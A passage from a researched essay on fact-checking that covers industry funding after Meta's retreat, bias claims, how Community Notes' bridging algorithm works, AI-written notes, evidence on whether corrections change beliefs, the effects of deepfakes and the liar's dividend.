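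The decision hurt an industry that had come to depend on Meta for revenue. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries. Meta's programme supplied 34.3% of their revenue on average in 2025, down from 45.5% a year earlier, although it was still running outside the United States. Revenue fell at 45.3% of organisations, and 38.3% cut full-time staff, up from 14.9% in 2024. Only 22.6% called themselves financially sustainable. Yet 62% said their audience had grown. About half called deepfakes and other synthetic media a major challenge.

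Ryan counted more than 30 fact-checking projects that stopped publishing in 2025 and 10 that started. The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column after almost twenty years. The total number of projects has fallen by only about 4% since June 2025, but the sector has less money just as checking a video has become harder.

Meta's replacement, Community Notes, has grown quickly. By September 2026 it had 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 published notes, or about one note for every 28 contributors, according to Mündges (2026) in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*. Meta then began testing it in 16 Latin American countries, where it plans to drop professional fact-checking if the tests go well. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that the Oversight Board, which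 independently reviews Meta's content decisions, urged the company to keep both.

### Charges of bias

Critics say fact-checkers target one party. NewsBusters, a conservative site that monitors the media, counted the fact-checker PolitiFact's ratings of officials in the first three months of 2026 (*So Far in 2026, PolitiFact Implies the Democrats NEVER Mangle a Fact*, 2026). PolitiFact checked Republicans 32 times and Democrats 11 times. It rated 22 of the Republican claims "Mostly False" or worse, and none of the Democratic ones.

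Much of the difference comes from President Trump, who accounted for 17 of the 32 Republican checks. Without him the count is 15 to 11. *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans* examined every member of Congress from 2018 to 2021 and found no evidence that PolitiFact checked Republicans more often. PolitiFact focused on prominent members, and 20% of representatives received 90% of the checks.

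The difference in verdicts is harder to dismiss. Excluding Trump's claims, 9 of 15 Republican claims and none of 11 Democratic claims received a bad rating. If both parties' claims were equally likely to do badly, all nine bad ratings would fall on Republican claims by chance about once in 600 times. Either the Republicans checked that quarter said more false things, or PolitiFact picked weaker Republican claims or judged them more harshly, and a tally of ratings isn't enough to tell which.

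Corrections written by volunteers also suggest that Republicans share more misinformation than Democrats. Thomas Renault, Mosleh and Rand studied English-language notes that users added to posts on X, formerly Twitter, from January 2023 to June 2024. X shows a note only if users who usually disagree both find it helpful. They found that 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats received such notes, according to beSpacific's *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*. Renault told the Oxford Internet Institute that Republicans would therefore face more sanctions even if platforms stopped using professional fact-checkers. This supports the fact-checkers but doesn't rule out bias, because volunteers still choose which posts to write about.

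Critics also point to fact-checkers' politics. The Washington Free Beacon's *Nearly 100 Percent of Political Contributions From Fact Checkers Go to Democrats* covers four election cycles of US donations from people who gave their occupation as "fact checker". Democrats and liberal groups received $22,580 of the $22,683 donated. The sum is tiny, and the job title also includes researchers who check a magazine's own articles before publication. Still, most American fact-checkers probably vote Democratic.

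The best evidence that fact-checkers' affiliations affect their work comes from France. Louis-Sidois, in *Both Judge and Party?*, compared the country's six main general-interest fact-checkers, all attached to news outlets, and found that they were less likely to check people and groups on their own outlet's side of politics.

Fact-checkers reply by pointing to their published rules. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* reports that PolitiFact asks whether a statement contains a checkable fact, leaves a misleading impression, matters, and is likely to spread. Rules like these select newsworthy claims rather than a representative sample, so the totals are not a sound measure of which party lies more. The rules also leave editors plenty of discretion.

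Even when every verdict is correct, selective checking misleads readers who take a lack of checking as approval, because a party whose claims go unchecked looks more honest than it is.

### Distrusting the checker and believing the label

In 2024, Cameron Martel and David Rand tested whether warning labels work on people who distrust fact-checkers. They pooled 21 experiments in which 14,133 participants judged true and false news posts. Some participants saw warnings on most of the false posts and others saw none. The labels cut belief in false posts by 27.6% on average, and by 12.9% among the people who trusted fact-checkers least.

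If a reader thinks a post is as likely to be true as false, a 27.6% cut lowers belief from 50% to 36.2%. That is the correct response to a label 1.8 times as likely to appear on a false post as on a true one. A 12.9% cut lowers belief to 43.6%, which is correct if the label is 1.3 times as likely to appear on a false post. Even the most distrustful group therefore treated the label as weak evidence.

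Both findings can be true because they measure different things. Surveys measure opinions of fact-checkers as a group, and a Republican who thinks fact-checkers single out Republicans will say they are unfair. The same person may accept that a particular video is fake, especially when it has nothing to do with party politics. Some people probably also answer the survey to show loyalty to their party. And a warning may work partly by making readers pause, whoever issued it.

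However, participants in an experiment look at the labels researchers show them. Outside the laboratory, people who distrust fact-checkers can move to a platform without labels, and politicians can campaign to have the labels removed. Stated distrust may therefore matter more for whether fact-checking survives than for whether it works on the people who see it.

In *Whose Pants Are on Fire?* (2024), Randy Stein and Caroline Meyersohn found in two studies that readers trusted journalists less for correcting a false claim than for confirming a true one. One likely reason is that a correction accuses somebody, so readers look for a motive. Fact-checkers spend most of their time correcting, so they may lose trust even when they do their job well. They might regain some by confirming genuine footage as often as they expose fakes, which would also help people whose real recordings are dismissed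 as AI-generated.

### The Community Notes algorithm

Advocates of replacing appointed fact-checkers with open processes argue that no small group should have the power to choose what to check and issue verdicts. If anyone can propose a correction and people with opposing views must approve it, there is no staff whose political donations could suggest bias and no editor for a government to threaten. People also find it harder to dismiss a correction that members of their own side endorsed.

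Twitter began testing a system for correction by crowds in 2021 under the name Birdwatch, now X's Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. Meta uses a similar system, in which each note must link to a source and a contributor's first ten ratings do not count.

A simple majority vote would hand control to the larger party, so X's program works differently. Its core formula, which X publishes with the code, predicts how a given rater will score a given note:

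predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The number μ is the average generosity of all raters, and i_u is how much more generous than average this rater is. The numbers f_u and f_n describe the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and the predicted rating rises when their signs match and falls when they differ. The term i_n is the note's helpfulness after the program has allowed for viewpoint.

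The program searches for the numbers that best reproduce all past ratings, without any labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. People who tend to rate alike end up with similar values of f_u. A note appears under the post if the note's i_n is above roughly 0.40 and its viewpoint number is not extreme. X has since added many refinements, but the system is still based on agreement across viewpoints.

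In a hypothetical case, raters judge two notes arguing that the clip of the minister taking a bribe is genuine. The minister's opponents have a viewpoint of +1 and the supporters −1, μ is 0.2, and every rater has average generosity. Eight opponents and two supporters rate the first note. All the opponents find it helpful, and both supporters reject it. The formula must then give 1 for opponents and 0 for supporters, so 0.2 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0, which gives i_n = 0.3 and f_n = 0.5. The note stays hidden, although 80% of its raters found it helpful.

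| Note on the bribe clip | Opponents who found it helpful | Supporters who found it helpful | Overall approval | Viewpoint (f_n) | Helpfulness (i_n) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.30 | Hidden |
| Second note | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 70% | 0.10 | 0.50 | Shown |
| Second note after three more supporters reject it | 4 of 5 | 3 of 8 | 54% | 0.21 | 0.39 | Hidden |

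The example leaves out the small penalties that the real program uses to keep its numbers close to zero, but it still shows that the system rewards agreement between the camps regardless of their size. The last row shows a weakness, because three determined supporters can hide the second note. The real program has safeguards, but blocking agreement will always be easier than producing it. In simulations published in 2025, Bao Tran Truong and colleagues found that a small minority of dishonest raters could suppress helpful notes.

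Requiring agreement between opposing camps can also let through a false note that both believe, and it will block a true one that either camp refuses to accept. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* adds that X's formula assumes one main line of division. In a country divided by religion, language and caste as well as party, majority groups that disagree about politics might approve the same false note about a minority.

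The Board also warned that in repressive states, or where armed groups run networks of accounts, the raters may be controlled by the government or militia whose claims they are judging. It advised Meta to withhold notes from countries in crisis or protracted conflict, where disputed footage tends to matter most.

### What notes achieve in practice

Once a note appears on a post, reposts fall by nearly 50% and replies and quotes by more than 30%, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of four years of research. The effect on a post's total spread is smaller, because much of the sharing happens before the note appears. If three quarters of a post's reposts come before the note, halving the rest reduces the total by only an eighth.

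Notes arrive late. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health posts. The median wait for the first note was 10.4 hours, and raters needed another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict. LatamChequea (2025), a network of Latin American fact-checkers, cited an average delay of 14 days on X. The two figures may not conflict, because a few very late notes can pull an average far above the median, but both delays are too long to counter a fabricated video in election week.

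Most proposed notes never appear. In the same health data, 87.9% of notes never attracted enough votes for a verdict. In the review, 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never displayed one. Some of those notes were surely bad, and the system is designed to hide bad notes.

In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (2026), Alexios Mantzarlis, the first director of the IFCN, compared the crowd's coverage with that of professionals. Of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had checked since April 2025, only 3.0% carried a note, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under the old programme, and that its system is young.

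A reader learns almost nothing about whether a post is true from seeing no note on it. Even if true posts never carried notes, seeing none on an Instagram post would raise a reader's belief in it from 50% to only 50.8%. On X, belief would rise to 55.7%.

The crowd also writes about different things than fact-checkers do. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, collected 6,519 published notes from the month before the US midterm elections. About a quarter were about politics. Some corrected politicians, whom Meta's paid fact-checkers had not been allowed to rate, but many gave opinions or unnecessary context.

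Notes do not seem to reduce misleading posts by the people they correct. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no significant overall change in what corrected accounts posted afterwards. The quarter of accounts that had been most misleading increased their misleading posts by 8.3%. Earlier studies in the review found that corrected users posted less often.

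The evidence that people trust crowds more than experts is weaker than supporters of crowd correction suggest. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* reports a study in which Americans rated corrections from 0 to 1. Warnings without an explanation scored 0.59 when they came from experts and 0.57 when they came from the community, while community notes that explained what was wrong scored 0.63. The higher score came with the explanation, which experts can also provide. In the Boston University poll, 48% of adults found it acceptable for platforms to rely on notes, compared with 63% for fact-checkers, although a third had no opinion about notes.

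Crowds also rely on the professional fact-checkers they might replace. In 2025 Nadav Borenstein and colleagues found that X's notes cited fact-checkers up to five times as often as earlier research had reported. Notes on posts that belonged to a wider misleading narrative were twice as likely to cite them. A volunteer can link to an investigation of a missile video but can rarely carry one out. On present evidence, crowds are better at getting professional findings seen and accepted than at producing their own. If fact-checkers close, volunteers will have less to cite. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network, a professional body, made a similar point when it urged Meta to combine crowd notes with professional fact-checking (EFCSN, 2026).

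### Notes written by AI

Since 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose Community Notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) justified this on the grounds that people and language models both write notes but only people rate them, so a machine cannot publish a correction that humans of differing views reject. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers made the system faster and increased the number of helpful notes X displayed. Indicator has reported that eight AI bots write half of X's notes.

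In a field test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that raters approved 13.07% of one AI writer's notes and 18.02% of human notes. This comparison is unfair to the AI because it posted its notes later, so they collected fewer ratings, and the formula penalises notes with few ratings. The AI still had a higher approval rate than 84.7% of individual human writers.

Community Notes is now short of raters. According to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, X receives far more notes than its volunteers can evaluate, and most remain without a verdict. Some of those have plenty of ratings, but X's program blocks them because early votes split sharply along ideological lines. More AI writers would not help with either problem. *Better with Experience* (2026) points out that writing notes faster does not shorten the delay in rating them. X could also let AI systems rate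 notes, but readers would then rely on machines' judgement instead of agreement among people.

### What would favour the crowd

Mantzarlis started from posts that AFP had chosen, so his figures measure how often the crowd covers AFP's subjects. Had he started from Meta's notes, he would probably also have found few matching AFP checks. A fair comparison would sample disputed posts at random, weighted towards widely seen ones, and give every post to both a professional team and a crowd.

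The researchers would need to know the right answers independently. They could include recordings they had filmed or fabricated themselves and claims that a court or inquiry later resolved. They would count how many posts each group judged within a few hours, how many fakes it passed as genuine and how many real recordings it rejected. They would also measure how far belief moved among people whose side the verdict went against, since persuading such people is supposed to be crowds' main advantage.

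To settle disputes better than professional fact-checkers, crowds would have to be at least as accurate and shift the losing side's views further, including on posts that split the parties. They would also have to do this before any professional had published anything, because otherwise they might only be passing on a fact-checker's work. X releases its notes and ratings, so outsiders could run part of this comparison there. Meta told the Oversight Board that it planned to publish data comparable to X's. In November 2026 it was still publishing only a dashboard of about 40 notes from the previous day, and it declined to tell Mantzarlis what more it would share.

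## Whether debunkings change what people believe

Fact-checkers and volunteers who write notes assume that readers who see a good correction will believe the false claim less. In the 2010s many researchers thought the opposite could happen. In a 2010 study, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave 130 students a mock news story about President George W. Bush's case for war in Iraq. Some copies added that American inspectors had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. Conservative students who read this correction were more likely than those who did not to say that Iraq had possessed such weapons. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect.

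If corrections usually backfired, an institution would do better to ignore a fake than expose it. In IET's *Fact checking shown to be highly effective in four country study*, the political scientist Thomas Wood recalled that researchers used to agree corrections were "aggravating the problem and making people more entrenched in their false beliefs".

### The search for the backfire effect

Wood and Ethan Porter tested for the backfire effect on 52 political issues, with more than 10,000 participants, and did not reliably find it on any of them. Nyhan and Reifler had already failed to reproduce their weapons result among conservatives as a whole when they repeated the Iraq experiment a few months later.

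Psychologists had also proposed that a correction could strengthen belief in a myth by repeating it, since people tend to believe claims that feel familiar. According to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, the only clear demonstration came from an unpublished manuscript about a flyer that set out myths and facts on the flu vaccine. Half an hour after reading it, many people remembered some of the myths as facts. New experiments did not find the effect. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated a later vaccine study that had seemed to confirm the effect, and they did not find it either.

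Corrections may still backfire in some cases. In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023) showed people corrections of claims they had not seen before. The corrections did not backfire, either immediately or a week later. In a third experiment, people who had reason to doubt the correction relied on the myth more when they answered in their own words, but not when they used rating scales. This is thin evidence, but the effect, if real, would matter for an institution that much of the public distrusts.

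Averages can also hide people whose beliefs become less accurate after a debunking. *Does fact-checking COVID-19 fake news on social media correct readers’ false beliefs?* reports that, for one story, 41.4% of young Chinese readers moved towards the truth after a fact-check, 44.5% did not move and 14.1% moved away from it, mostly from being unsure to believing the story. Some of that 14.1% is probably noise, because people often change their answer when asked the same question twice.

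### How far corrections move beliefs, and for how long

*The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (Porter and Wood, 2021) tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Fact-checks lowered belief in the false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, or about 15% of the scale's range. Most of the effects were still visible more than two weeks later. Reading the false claims had raised belief by less than 0.07 points, so the fact-checks must mostly have changed views that people already held.

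Chan and Albarracin (2025), in a *Reply to* critics of their research, put the effect of correcting false claims about science at d = 0.39. The unit d, which researchers use to pool results from many experiments, is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. At 0.39, the average person who saw a correction believes the claim less than about 65% of the people who did not see one. This effect is far smaller than the 1.14 to 1.33 reported in *Debunking*, an earlier meta-analysis (a study that pools experiments) covering 6,878 people and false claims of many kinds.

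In a 2023 meta-analysis, Chan and Albarracin concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful (d = 0.11, not statistically distinguishable from zero). Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, traced this null result to pooling two different measurements. Some experiments compared people who saw a correction with people who saw only the false claim, which measured how much the correction reduced belief. Others compared people who saw a correction with people who never saw the claim, which measured how much false belief remained. The meta-analysis entered the remaining belief as a negative number and averaged it with the effects of the corrections.

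Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares averaging a correction's effect with the belief that remains to judging a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost gives zero, even though the dieter lost weight. When he separated the two measurements, the corrections had an effect of 0.48 and the remaining belief was 0.39. Chan and Albarracin reply that only 28% of the experiments measured both, and that they never said corrections had no effect. They define debunking as eliminating a false belief, so by their measure a correction that removes half of the belief scores zero.

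The two sides disagree mostly about wording, since their results are similar. Simmons's figures imply that corrections removed roughly 55% of the false belief, and the figures in *Debunking* imply between 52% and 64%. These are rough calculations across unlike experiments, and Simmons warns against relying on any of the averages, but the laboratory evidence suggests that corrections remove a bit more than half of the false belief.

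Real-world corrections probably do worse. Chan and Albarracin found signs that researchers leave studies of ineffective corrections unpublished, which would inflate the average. They also reproduce a 2020 finding by Nathan Walter and colleagues that the effect of fact-checks on beliefs becomes negligible as experiments come closer to how people encounter them in daily life. Entrenched beliefs also change less. Dolan (2026) reports in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* that a recent meta-analysis found an average effect of only 0.16 for conspiracy theories. Long conversations with AI models have done better.

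The effects also fade. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* followed 6,983 people in two experiments. Their beliefs changed immediately after a fact-check and then drifted back. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* notes that earlier studies often found decay within days or weeks. Porter and Wood's finding of effects at two weeks is among the more hopeful results, but a court case or an inquiry can last for years.

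Corrections work least well on people with something at stake. *Combatting rumors around the French election* tested fact-checks that French newsrooms had published during the 2017 presidential campaign. The fact-checks lowered belief in the rumours much less among French participants than among Americans, who had no vote in the election. Each article carried the logos of several newsrooms that had agreed on the verdict. The logos were meant to make the article more credible, but they didn't seem to help.

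### Correcting a claim without changing an opinion

People can accept a correction without changing their opinion of the person it concerns. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood showed people a correction of Donald Trump's claims about rising crime. Trump's supporters then gave more accurate answers about crime, but liked him no less. In the British experiments reported in *Would I lie to you?*, fact-checks of politicians' statements led participants to believe true statements more and false ones less, but participants were still more inclined to believe politicians from the party they supported.

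A debunking can reasonably change a voter's opinion of a politician less than it changes their belief in the debunked claim. A voter who dislikes a minister for ten reasons still has nine after learning that one is false. By the same reasoning, an invented bribe should do a minister very little harm among voters who learn that it was invented. It is a problem when a false accusation lowers voters' opinion of the minister and the correction doesn't restore it.

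Changing how people act is harder than changing what they believe. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a review of research on this difference, stresses that people build a causal story of an event and are reluctant to give up part of it if that leaves a gap. A correction that explains what happened instead fills the gap that "this is false" alone would leave. Official inquiries have an advantage over warning labels here because they have the time and legal powers to provide such an explanation.

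### Debunkings by governments

Governments also debunk rumours, often on matters in which they have a stake. For *A War of (Mis)Information* (2017), the political scientist Haifeng Huang had Chinese internet users read rumours that reflected badly on the authorities, and some then read an official rebuttal. The rumours lowered trust in the government among people of very different backgrounds. The rebuttals generally reduced belief in the rumours but often did not restore trust. They did so only if the government produced solid and vivid evidence, or if public figures whom people saw as independent endorsed the denial.

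A citizen who knows that officials deny nearly everything has good reason to give their denials little weight. Suppose a government denies 95% of false rumours and 80% of true ones. Its denial then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 in favour of the rumour being false, so a citizen who thought the rumour as likely as not should still give it a 46% chance of being true. If the government denied only 10% of true rumours, an identically worded denial would lower that chance to under 10%.

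Authorities lose credibility when their denials turn out to be false. Wang and Huang (2021), in *When “Fake News” Becomes Real*, found that when authorities denied a rumour and later had to confirm it, people in China believed official denials less and were less satisfied with the government. Governments that publish altered photographs run the same risk if someone detects the alterations.

A case from China suggests that an official rebuttal can quiet a controversy without producing agreement. In March 2019 parents in Chengdu accused a school of serving spoiled food, and the accusations spread on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. Four days into the uproar, the local government announced that its investigation had found the claims false. Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Wedging and Chilling*, compared posts from just before and just after the announcement. People shared much less material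 about the case, especially those critical of the government, but the views they expressed about the facts barely changed. Zhang and Gao conclude that the rebuttal divided the protesters and signalled that it was time to stop. Posts are an imperfect measure of belief, because people convinced by the investigation may have stopped posting, and Chinese users have good reasons not to write what they think.

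### Rulings and the polls around them

Pollsters have occasionally measured beliefs before and after a real debunking. In April 2011 Gallup found that 24% of Americans thought President Barack Obama was definitely or probably born abroad, which would have made him ineligible for office. On 27 April the White House published his full birth certificate. By early May the share had fallen to 13% overall, and from 43% to 23% among Republicans.

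That large change came from a document, but it did not last. The political scientist Adam Berinsky tracked the question in YouGov's polls and found that by early 2012 Republicans were about as doubtful as they had been before the release. In March 2012 investigators working for an Arizona sheriff announced that the certificate was a computer-generated forgery. The argument did not require generative AI or an account of how the forgery was done.

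There were many more rulings on the 2020 presidential election, but they did not visibly change what people believed. In mid-November 2020, a Monmouth University poll found that 32% of Americans believed Joe Biden had won because of voter fraud. Over the following weeks, Georgia finished counting about five million ballots by hand, the attorney general, William Barr, said the Justice Department had found no fraud large enough to have changed the result, and courts rejected roughly sixty lawsuits. When Monmouth asked again in June 2021, the figure was still 32%.

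The rulings may still have had some effect, since Trump spent those months repeating the accusation and the figure might have risen if judges had said nothing. Many of the lawsuits also failed on procedural grounds, so those rulings gave doubters little information about the ballots. But the poll shows that courts, auditors and a sympathetic attorney general, who all agreed, could not persuade most doubters while the doubters' own leader contradicted them.

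Experiments on the same subject are more encouraging. In *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (2025), John Carey, Nyhan and colleagues tested two kinds of message in the United States and Brazil, where supporters of Jair Bolsonaro also alleged fraud. One, shown before people saw the accusations, explained how officials protect the vote. The other quoted people who had no partisan motive to defend the result. Both raised confidence in the election and lowered belief in fraud. However, the participants had to read the messages, and no politician was disputing them.

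### Fakes that viewers know are fake

Most of this research concerns written claims. A synthetic video might be harder to dismiss, because a viewer who knows that a confession is fake has still seen it. Information can keep shaping people's judgement after they accept that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested for this effect in three experiments.

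The second experiment, with 275 Americans, is the most informative. Participants read about a fictional local official, John Carter, and watched a one-minute hidden-camera video in which he seemed to admit, in a bar, that he had taken a bribe. Some saw an actor's genuine performance and others a deepfake with a different man's face. Before watching, some participants read a warning that deepfakes exist, some read that this video was a deepfake, and some received no warning. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". A control group watched a version in which slot-machine noise covered the incriminating words, and its average rating was −0.29.

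| Warning before the video | Guilt rating after the genuine video | Guilt rating after the deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | 2.14 |
| "Deepfakes exist" | 1.49 | 0.73 |
| "This video is a deepfake" | 1.29 | 0.62 |

The unflagged deepfake was as damning as the real thing. It raised the rating by 2.43 points above the control group's, and the specific warning removed 1.52 points (63%) of that increase. The remaining 37% is close to what we would expect from meta-analyses of written corrections, so this evidence suggests that a deepfake video is no harder to debunk than a written claim.

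Some of that remainder is reasonable, because a person who thinks the warning might be mistaken should keep some suspicion of Carter. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore looked separately at the 47 people who saw the deepfake after either kind of warning and said they thought it was fake. These people still rated his guilt at 0.43, and 45% of them cited the video as a reason to believe he was guilty, compared with 10% of the control group. This is the continued influence effect, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the group was small and seems to have included people who answered only "maybe" when asked whether the video was a deepfake.

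Clark and Lewandowsky also caution that, because Carter and the fake were both fictional, some participants may have lost track of which level of the fiction the question was about. Someone watching a film will similarly call the murderer guilty while knowing that nobody died. The participants' written explanations showed no sign of this confusion, but the experiments cannot rule it out.

Viewers' explanations showed that the warning itself had little influence. Of the 28 people who saw the specific warning and thought the deepfake was fake, 12 mentioned the warning and 20 mentioned something in the video, such as a visual defect. Better generators will remove these defects. The third experiment, in 2024, used a fake made with a newer tool that had learned from a single three-minute recording of an actor. It showed a vegan influencer confessing that somebody had seen her eating a burger.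 After a specific warning, 60% of viewers thought it was fake, compared with 82% for the older face-swap, and they rated her guilt at 1.04. The two videos differ in too many ways to compare them cleanly, but the lower percentage for the newer one is what one would expect if viewers trust what they see more than they trust labels.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), including Clark and Lewandowsky, repeated the test on a larger scale in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. In their first experiment, 1,250 British participants read about a hit-and-run in which nobody had identified the driver, and most then watched a deepfake of a witness who named a local politician. A warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake, and that its content was therefore probably false, clearly reduced ratings of the politician's guilt, but these ratings remained well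 above those of people who saw no video.

The researchers expected the warning to work better if the witness seemed less credible. In the first experiment they gave her either a British or an Indian accent, because earlier studies had found that listeners trust foreign accents less. Participants instead found the Indian-accented version more believable, perhaps because they were better at hearing flaws in an accent they knew. In the second experiment, with another 1,250 people, a voiceover introduced her either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The second introduction lowered the guilt ratings, but even with the warning, it removed only about half of the video's effect.

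Spearing and colleagues attribute this to a gap in the story. The briefing told participants that a mother had been injured and a white car had fled, but it gave no suspect. The fake video supplied one, and the warning removed him without offering another. If that is right, an institution that calls the video fake would help most by also explaining who was driving, or at least who made the video and why. Spearing and colleagues suggest testing warnings that explain the likely motive. They also point out that their warning filled the screen for at least five seconds, which few labels on a social media feed do.

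Both teams warned people in advance. Michael Hameleers and colleagues instead tested fact-checks shown immediately after deepfakes of real politicians. Their study, *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), draws on experiments from 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Some Americans saw a deepfake in which the Democratic leader Nancy Pelosi sympathised with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. Some Dutch participants saw one in which the moderate Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma gave an extreme speech against immigration.

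Petrova (2026), *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, found that most viewers judged deepfakes of politicians far less believable than genuine speeches but still thought less of the politicians. The damage was greatest among people who had supported them. Point-by-point fact-checks made the videos even less believable but did not repair the politicians' reputations. A general lesson in media literacy had almost no effect on believability or reputations.

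The harm had largely faded by the end of the week, and the fact-checks played no part in that. This is reassuring for a politician with a long career, but not for one who faces an election the next day. Each participant in the experiment also saw only one clip, once or twice. Americans who saw it twice thought worse of Pelosi than those who saw it once, and a real campaign would show it far more often. The videos used voice actors and had visible glitches, and both politicians said things that were very out of character, so a subtler modern fake might fool more people and leave a fact-check with more false beliefs to correct.

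### Agreement, silence and being right

In all these experiments the researchers knew which video was fake, but institutions often don't. Clark and Lewandowsky's results suggest that a wrong debunking is persuasive too. When the video was genuine, a warning that it was a deepfake still lowered the rating of Carter's guilt from 2.18 to 1.29. A drop in belief after an official correction is therefore no evidence that the correction was right.

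General warnings have a similar drawback, since they made people doubt the genuine confession as well as the fake one. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* found the same trade-off for several ways of teaching Americans to spot false claims. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings. Institutions can also confirm what is true. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in an experiment that warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked ones look more accurate, and that marking true headlines as verified removed this effect.

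If "settled" means that most people agree, a correction that halves belief in a false claim may not be enough. The warning labels that Martel and Rand studied had about the effect of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.8. If a fake bribe clip left the minister's supporters 10% sure the bribe was real and opponents 90% sure, a label of that strength would bring them to 6% and 83%. Both groups would be closer to the truth, but the gap between them would shrink only from 80 points to 77.

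People can act on a ruling they don't believe. Biden took office although a third of the country thought he had cheated, and the users in Chengdu stopped sharing the story although they seemed no more convinced. A dishonest ruling can settle a dispute in this way too. A government whose investigation falsely found that the school's food was safe could also have expected users to stop sharing the story.

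On the eve of Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a deepfake showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. The Week's *Believe it when AI see it* reports that she won. Her win doesn't show that the corrections worked, because she was the clear favourite and nobody knows how many people saw the video, saw a correction or stayed at home. Voters only had to believe a correction for a day. If a fake accused a candidate of a crime, they would have to believe the correction for much longer.

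### A field study that could decide

Laboratory experiments cannot show how debunking affects people who see a fake among friends, hear their own side defend it and can scroll past the correction. Field evidence is scarce even for prebunking, the practice of teaching people about misleading techniques or claims in advance. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, found few field studies of prebunking and none that measured whether people went on to share false claims.

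Platforms know who watched a clip, so they could run a better test. When a newsroom or court establishes that a clip is fake, the platform would notify a random sample of its viewers and delay the notice to the rest. One version of the notice would give only the verdict, and another would also explain what really happened. After a day, a fortnight and three months, researchers would ask both groups whether the event took place and what they thought of the person in the clip. They would also check what people had shared. The delay raises an ethical problem because it leaves some people deceived for longer, though at present most viewers of a fake never receive a notice.

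The study would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. If only one person in four opened the notice, the average effect would shrink to 0.025, and each group would need about 25,000 people. A university could not afford a study of that size, but Meta or X could easily run one.

Researchers could study inquiries in much the same way, because governments usually announce the publication date in advance. They could survey a panel beforehand, send a random half a short account of the findings on the day, and survey everyone again three months later. The important result would be the change among people whose side the findings went against. If it lasted, institutions would have good reason to explain their rulings to the public at length. If it had vanished, as Republican acceptance of Obama's birth certificate did within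 a year, they would do better to spend the money on reminders, or on reaching people before a fake does.

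## Whether fakes make people reject real evidence

When an institution holds a genuine recording, the person it incriminates can call the recording fake, and part of the public may agree. Chesney and Citron predicted this benefit to liars, known as the liar's dividend, before anyone had measured it. The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno then tested for it in five experiments on 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022.

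### Claims of fakery against text and video

The researchers used real scandals in which four politicians, two from each party and none still in office, made offensive or embarrassing remarks. Some participants watched a video of the remark and others read about it. The researchers then showed some participants a statement, written in the politician's name, that called the story fake. One version appealed to uncertainty, much as Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, did when he dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying "You can forge anything these days". The other accused the politician's opponents of a smear. All participants then said how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

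Two of the experiments, nearly two years apart, compared text with video directly. The table shows how much support, in standard deviations, each claim gained compared with saying nothing.

| How people learned of the scandal | What the politician claimed | February 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Nobody can tell what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Text | Opponents invented it | 0.15 | 0.21 |
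| Video | Nobody can tell what is true | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Video | Opponents invented it | No clear effect | 0.14 |

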